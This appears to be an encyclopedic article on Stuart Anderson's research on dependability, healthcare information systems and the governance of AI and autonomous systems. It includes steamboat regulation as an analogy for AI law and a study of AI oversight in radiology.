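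An evolutionary hazard arises when people start using a technology in ways its makers do not control. Engineers designed text messaging for short notes between phones. Banks later began to send login codes by text, so control of a phone number could give access to someone's savings. Criminals then persuaded phone companies to move victims' numbers to new SIM cards so that they would receive the codes. The hazard came from the new use, since text messaging itself had hardly changed. The classes of hazard overlap, because this fraud also crosses the boundary between a phone company and a bank.

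Performativity hazards, which are less intuitive, arise when a technology changes the behaviour of its users until they become so alike that the group loses its resilience. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many large American investors used a computer-guided strategy called portfolio insurance, which told them to sell as prices fell. This can protect one investor, but when many follow it at once, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. A market with more varied strategies would have had more buyers.

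The publisher quotes Piotr Cholda, who wrote in *Computing Reviews* that Anderson and Felici treat the subject "at a very high level" and discuss it thoroughly in qualitative terms. That is a fair description of the classes. They can prompt an engineer to ask who else depends on a system, or what else people might use it for, but they give no way to calculate how likely an accident is. The publisher says the book complements and extends classical approaches to risk, and an engineer who needs a numerical estimate will still have to use one of those approaches.

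The three classes appear again in *From Hazards To Resilience In Socio-Technical Healthcare Systems* (2013), which considers how they make an organisation's response to events flexible or brittle. A library catalogue names Siri Andersen as the first author, but this is probably a mistake for Stuart Anderson, because the paper describes the classes as "our earlier work" and Felici is a co-author. Siri Andersen co-wrote the previous chapter in the same volume, on blowouts in the petroleum industry, which would explain the confusion.

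### Patient records and mammography

Anderson regarded healthcare as one of the most challenging settings for information systems, because its organisations overlap and have to protect confidential data. Much of the research there was ethnographic, meaning that researchers watched staff at work instead of relying on manuals or surveys. One DIRC study looked at how NHS staff use classifications in systems that manage patient information. If two clinics use the same code for different things, their combined figures will be wrong even though every entry looks valid. Anderson writes that the study had already changed practices in Lothian, the area around Edinburgh, but does not say which ones.

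He also lists a £140,112 project on electronic health records, from 2002 to 2005, and a £300,000 project on training for breast screening, from 2007 to 2010. He does not mark himself as leader of either. The second aimed to help mammogram readers when Scotland switched from film to digital images. The team studied their work in detail and built a computer-based training tool, and in 2010 Anderson, Procter, Hartswood and two others published a paper on ways of scoring trainees.

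Anderson says users considered the tool a success. He is more tentative about its adoption, saying in one place that the Scottish screening programme is likely to use it and in another that the team is looking at rolling it out. Neither statement is evidence that the programme adopted it.

Anderson also extended his work to public health during his 2004–5 sabbatical. He built links with the World Health Organization in Geneva, and reports that its disease control unit deployed some software from Edinburgh. He described developing such contacts as slow work.

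### Self-managing computers

In October 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. According to *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), the company cited software with tens of millions of lines of code that needed skilled staff to install, configure, tune and maintain it. The proposed remedy was autonomic computing, in which systems configure, repair, protect and optimise themselves. *Autonomic Computing* (2003) explores whether this could also make systems more dependable, as some researchers hoped.

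In *Making Autonomic Computing Systems Accountable*, Anderson, Hartswood and colleagues (2003) raised the problem of how autonomic computing systems can be accountable for their behaviour to the people dealing with them. Accountability here has more to do with whether people can make sense of what the system is doing while they use it than with blame.

Suppose a data centre's software detects a failing machine at night and moves a payroll program to another one. In the morning the program is slow. The operator needs to know whether the slowness is part of the repair or a new fault, because stepping in might undo the repair and waiting might delay everyone's pay. A log of every action the software took would contain the answer, but perhaps among thousands of other entries. A short summary would be easier to read but might omit the detail the operator needs.

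Anderson and his co-authors, including Procter, concluded that this problem has no technological solution. They called on designers to engage with users and learn at first hand what it is like to be one. Better logs and explanations would clearly help the operator, so the conclusion sounds stronger than it needs to be. But someone still has to decide what an explanation should include, and that depends on what operators know and are trying to do, which designers can't learn from the software.

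### After 2012

Anderson's later interests included collective adaptive systems, in which many people and machines adjust to one another with no one in overall control. For example, if thousands of drivers follow navigation apps around the same traffic jam, they may cause another one on the side roads, and the apps will then redirect them again. He spent most of 2010 working with the University of Trento and others on a bid for a European research programme in future technologies, worth around 100 million euros a year for ten years.

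His other main subject was information infrastructures, the large, long-lived arrangements of systems and organisations that services such as healthcare depend on. According to the University of Edinburgh, he worked with NHS 24, Scotland's telephone and online health service, and other Scottish agencies to develop a Digital Health Institute, which was meant to encourage innovation and the exchange of knowledge.

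He was principal investigator on four projects between 2015 and 2022. The first ran from June 2015 to May 2016, with J. Moore as co-investigator, the second from April 2016 to November 2018, and the other two from January 2019 to May 2022. The dates alone don't show which of his interests each project served.

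## Work on the governance of AI and autonomous systems

Anderson's most recent research is about machines that make decisions with little or no human control, from self-driving cars to software that reads medical scans. Much of it came out of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), a £33 million UK programme launched in 2020 with a hub and several research nodes. Anderson was a co-investigator on the £3.2 million node for governance and regulation, led by Subramanian Ramamoorthy, an Edinburgh professor of robotics. The other co-investigators included his long-standing colleague Robin Williams, the lawyer Phoebe Li and the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

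The node started from a weakness in existing rules, which assume that a person is in charge of the machine and can step in. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020), much aviation regulation depends on a pilot being able to take over from the autopilot at any time. The more decisions a machine makes, the harder it is to say who is liable when one goes wrong. The researchers planned a new framework for certifying autonomous systems, with software tools for developers and regulators, and a study of how and why these systems fail. Three of the node's partners had earlier links with Anderson: the safety consultancy Adelard, the research alliance SICSA and Scotland's Digital Health & Care Institute.

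A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. Ganesh (2024), in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, argues that such gaps arise because many people and firms contribute to an AI system and each knows and controls only part of it.

Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans misses a case, and the patient dies. The developer trained it only on scans from other hospitals. The hospital bought a product that a regulator had approved. The doctor could not see how the program reached its answer. Each has a partial excuse, so nobody may be answerable. The opposite can also happen, when one person takes all the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Madeleine Elish calls that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car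 that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2003, Anderson studied the related problem of how operators could make sense of self-managing computers.

### Lessons from steamboats

Bhargavi Ganesh began a PhD at Edinburgh in 2021, supervised by Anderson and Vallor. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Who's Responsible Anyway?*, she studied governance as a form of innovation that, like any other, people have to design, test and revise. In 2022 the three wrote *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It*, on what governments can learn about AI from American steamboat law. It won a best paper award at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics.

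Early steamboats were profitable, but their boilers often exploded. Frazier (2026), in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, counts forty-two explosions between 1825 and 1830, which killed about 273 people. Congress considered a safety law in 1824 but dropped it because the House felt it knew too little to legislate. Congress passed one in 1838, the year the *Moselle*'s boilers exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing.

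The 1838 Act required inspectors to make sure hulls were sound and boilers safe. As Lindsey (2026) explains in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Congress did not define "safe", so each inspector decided for himself. District judges, who knew no more about boilers than Congress did, chose the inspectors. They could not appoint anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood the boats. As Frazier points out, inspectors also lived on fees from the captains who hired them, so a strict inspector could expect less work.

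Congress tried again in 1852, thirty-three days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay*. The boat had been racing another on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats aboard. The new Act listed the permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits during the test, but without the violence of a steam explosion. The Act also required pilots and engineers to have licences for the first time.

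Local officials still carried out the inspections, some of them badly or corruptly. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis, and over 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people on board died. In 1871 Congress gave the work to a central Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications and could limit the number of passengers.

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor used this history to argue against the idea that AI is too new and complex for existing methods of regulation. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, they argued that governments already have many of the tools they need, provided they coordinate them. They said sceptics wrongly see regulation as something a government does once, when rules have to change as the technology and people's use of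 it change, and the first version will contain mistakes.

They concluded that AI needs independent government auditors. The captains' fees show why independence matters, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. They were more tentative about licensing, which they thought could be useful. They also warned that careless rules could create bad incentives or worsen existing imbalances of power. For example, if a licence to sell AI cost millions, only the largest firms could afford one.

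They also thought it helpful that countries regulate AI differently. Britain drew on American efforts when it passed its steamboat laws, while the United States borrowed engineering standards and penalties for inspectors from Britain and France. But governments can copy only what they can see working, so this benefit depends on somebody measuring the results.

The analogy is weakest on detecting harm. A boiler explosion was obvious even when engineers disagreed about its cause, but a hiring program that unfairly rejects one applicant in fifty does no visible damage, and the applicants may never learn that a program was involved. It was also clear which boat had exploded and who owned it. Ganesh acknowledges in her 2024 report, which Anderson did not co-write, that AI is harder to trace because developers build on models that others have openly shared. She adds that AI has so many uses that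 legislators struggle to define the illegitimate ones, and that relying on past policies can repeat past failures.

Trial and error also led to many deaths. The third Act came thirty-three years after the first. Vallor (2023), in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, cited this slowness to a US Senate committee as a reason to start early on AI, crediting Ganesh's research. She described Congress as taking "bold, quick steps" from 1838. That description is generous, because Congress had dropped a bill fourteen years earlier. Her argument works best for harms that come one at a time, as boiler explosions did, because legislators can learn from each. It is less reassuring about a failure too large to allow a second attempt.

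### Other readings of the same history

Frazier, writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about when to regulate. He argues that America prospered by trying new technologies first and regulating them once they had caused proven harm. Steamboats cut the cost of shipping 100 pounds upriver from New Orleans to Louisville from $5.00 in 1815 to $0.25 in 1860, and he doubts that operators could have experimented so freely under stricter rules. He adds that such rules might have pushed travellers on to other transport with its own dangers, citing 16.9 horse-related deaths per 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916.

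The Chicago figure is weak evidence because it comes from city streets half a century later and is little help in judging the alternatives to a long river journey. Frazier's account of the 1838 Act is also doubtful. He writes that Congress regulated engineers when it should have regulated boilers, but according to Lindsey, the Act required boiler inspections, and engineers needed no licence until 1852. Vague standards and poor inspectors better explain the Act's failure.

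He agrees with Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor more on method than on timing. He wants laws to have expiry dates and measures of success, so that legislators have to revisit them, and he criticises Congress for leaving a failed Act in place for fourteen years. He reports that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia research body, had identified the right target for regulation, but that its findings did not reach Congress. This is an argument against just waiting for evidence, because somebody also has to collect it and present it to legislators.

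Lindsey applies the history to Senate Bill 1047, a Californian bill on the most advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill left important technical details for officials to settle later, which Lindsey compares to the vagueness of the 1838 law. Lindsey recommends precise rules, central oversight and limits on how people use AI as well as on how firms build it. But another of the note's examples, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, suggests that precise rules can also fail. The Act set a speed limit of two miles per hour in towns and required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, rules that made little sense once engineers had built lighter cars. Whether officials are experts may matter more than whether the law leaves details to them, since the Inspection Service of 1871 also had broad power to write its own rules.

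These writers agree that the 1838 Act was poor and that Congress later improved on it. They disagree about whether a poor first law speeds up a better one, by giving legislators something to correct, or delays it, by letting them believe they have dealt with the problem. The question can't be settled from one country's history, because nobody knows when Congress would have passed a good law without the 1838 Act.

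### Advice to the UK government

In 2023 the UK government proposed to regulate AI through five broad principles, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. Fourteen TAS researchers, including Anderson, Williams, Li and Ramamoorthy, sent a joint response. Anderson endorsed the response, but it doesn't show which of its ideas were his.

In *AI regulation*, Krook, Downer, Winter and eleven colleagues (2023) argued that the government's light-touch approach could create responsibility gaps. One company may build a general-purpose model, a second may adapt it, and a third may use the adapted version on customers. If the first has few legal duties, each can blame another when something goes wrong. Krook and colleagues wanted an explicit chain of responsibility, in which each link is a duty between two named roles, and wanted people to settle responsibility before adopting a system.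 Anderson's partners at St Andrews had mapped duties in a similar way during the INDEED project.

They also thought the law relied too much on individuals to complain. A worker whose employer uses an algorithm to manage staff may not know about it, and may be unable to afford a lawyer. They preferred continuous monitoring, independent checks and a central reporting scheme like Britain's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines. Where the evidence can't show who was at fault, they suggested compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. That would close only part of the gap, because the victim would receive money but nobody would have to answer for the harm.

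At a TAS workshop in May 2023, regulators said they were short of technical experts on AI. Krook and colleagues therefore doubted that a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out products under supervision, would work unless regulators recruited more experts. They supported a legal duty on regulators to consider the five principles, but worried that a rigid duty would make it harder to adapt.

For the largest models, they wanted independent auditors to check safety before release, which is close to what Anderson and his co-authors had concluded from steamboats. Their proposal to put the Digital Markets Unit in charge of these models was less convincing, because the government had created the unit to promote competition among technology companies and it would have needed much new expertise.

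### Medical AI that keeps learning

Software that learns from new data can change after a regulator has approved it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023) examined what this means for medical devices, drawing on two workshops with people from industry, regulators and universities. Anderson was one of its four authors, as was Stephen Gilbert of the Technical University of Dresden.

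Developers who keep updating a program may improve it and fit it better to its users, but the safety evidence they collected then describes an earlier version. Freezing the program keeps the evidence valid but stops the improvement. Diagnostic AI on the market did not learn in real time, which the authors attribute partly to rules that require evidence about one specific product.

They found other gaps in the EU's law on medical devices. It sorts devices into risk classes mainly by the physical harm they could do to a patient. But a program trained on unrepresentative data might serve one group of patients slightly worse than others, and this might show only in population-wide figures, perhaps decades later. The law also makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for compliance, although several organisations may handle the data and software at different stages.

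One solution to the dilemma is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer tells the regulator beforehand what it may change and how it will test each change. For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes might allow retraining on new scans, provided that the new version still finds at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The firm could release any retrained version that met this standard without a new application, but it would need fresh approval before using the program to look for tumours. Li and colleagues note that Japan has allowed such plans since 2020 and that the US regulator had published draft guidance on them.

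Li and colleagues saw the UK moving towards American thinking but still judged the EU's framework the closest to the UK's. Northern Ireland remained under EU device law, and Great Britain's regulations still contained provisions from three older EU directives. Part of the analysis is out of date because it treats the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, as a proposal.

A change plan limits what the manufacturer may release, but a program that passes on the test scans can still do badly on one hospital's patients, so somebody has to check how it performs there. Anderson's next study with Ganesh looked at whether anyone does these checks.

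### Who answers for AI in radiology

In *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (2025), Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson studied how hospitals govern AI in radiology, the medical field where its use is most mature. Daniel Schiff researches AI policy at Purdue University. Kathrin Cresswell gave feedback on the research design. Anderson also took part in the 2025 evaluation of the NHS AI Lab that she led.

Ganesh interviewed 22 people by video between March 2024 and March 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half were in the US and half in the UK. Eight were radiologists and eight were radiation oncologists (counting medical physicists and clinical scientists). The rest were three researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator. Sixteen of the 22 had some experience of governing AI at a hospital, professional society or regulator.

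The sample over-represents places likely to govern AI well. All but one of the US participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early and have more money. The researchers had no access to staff at poorer hospitals and interviewed no IT specialists. They recruited partly through professional contacts and participants' recommendations, and one person coded nearly all the interviews. The results therefore can't show how common any arrangement is. But if well-funded hospitals struggle to monitor AI, poorer ones probably do too.

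Even within this group, practice varied widely across 15 institutions. The title comes from an American medical physicist, who called AI "the Wild West in medicine" and said that some hospitals might have no governance at all. Practice was no more uniform in the UK, despite its national health service. The government had paid for stroke-detection software across England, but each hospital worked out for itself how to adopt and oversee it. A US radiologist blamed AI's gradual arrival. Nobody expects to use a new type of scanner without training, the radiologist said, but software arrives one program at a time, until a department has five tools and isn't really tracking the quality of any of them.

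Most participants agreed that, for an individual patient, whoever signs the report or acts on it bears final responsibility, even if a program contributed. Some based this on legal liability, others on professional duty or on vendors' unwillingness to accept any blame. A few placed the main responsibility on hospitals or wanted vendors to share it, and one said that nobody should be responsible if everyone had acted in good faith. Several became less sure when they considered more autonomous AI.

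AI had already complicated relations between colleagues. A UK radiologist had heard of a case in which a program reported bleeding in a patient's brain, but the radiologist who reviewed the scan found none. The treating physician had seen the program's result and insisted on a second opinion, so the reviewing radiologist had to call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a program can add work and weaken a specialist's authority without making any decisions.

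Participants disagreed about who should monitor a program's performance over time. Some wanted each department to do it, while others preferred the NHS or an independent body. One US radiologist said their hospital lacked the resources and trusted vendors to report on their own products. Another participant said that getting a program approved took so much work that checking it later was an afterthought.

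This matters because individual doctors are badly placed to notice a decline. Suppose a hospital sees 200 brain bleeds a year, shared equally among 20 radiologists, and its program detects 95 per cent of them, missing 10. If a new scanner lowers the rate to 85 per cent, the program misses 30. Each radiologist then meets about one extra miss a year, which anyone might put down to chance. Only someone who pools the results will see that the program has got worse. Until then, doctors remain answerable for decisions they make with a tool whose decline they can't detect, and Ganesh and colleagues think this puts them at real risk of ending up in moral crumple zones.

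Regulatory approval does not guarantee that an AI tool will work on a hospital's own patients. A clinical scientist described a radiologist who had deployed several tools believing that a CE mark, the European sign of conformity, meant they would work on local patients. Some hospitals first run a tool in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real scans in the background while staff measure its performance. But several participants said that manufacturers were reluctant to allow trials. A UK radiologist complained that procurement rules made the hospital score the vendor's evidence and provided no real way to test the product on the hospital's own data.

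Much of the existing oversight depends on staff who volunteer to set up committees and write policies because they think someone should. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson call them governance entrepreneurs. Many were scientists who felt that senior managers overlooked their expertise. Some committees could refuse a product, but one participant feared that refusing too many would lead colleagues to bypass the committee. In some places, medical students or junior doctors on temporary contracts did the testing, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave.

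Participants wanted better training, a neutral source of performance data and fewer competing sets of guidelines. They also wanted national guidance and freedom to adapt it to their own patients, and these can conflict. A national body could pool results from many hospitals and spot a problem that no single hospital would notice. But it might miss a program that does well on average and badly in one hospital, so local staff would still need the time and authority to check.
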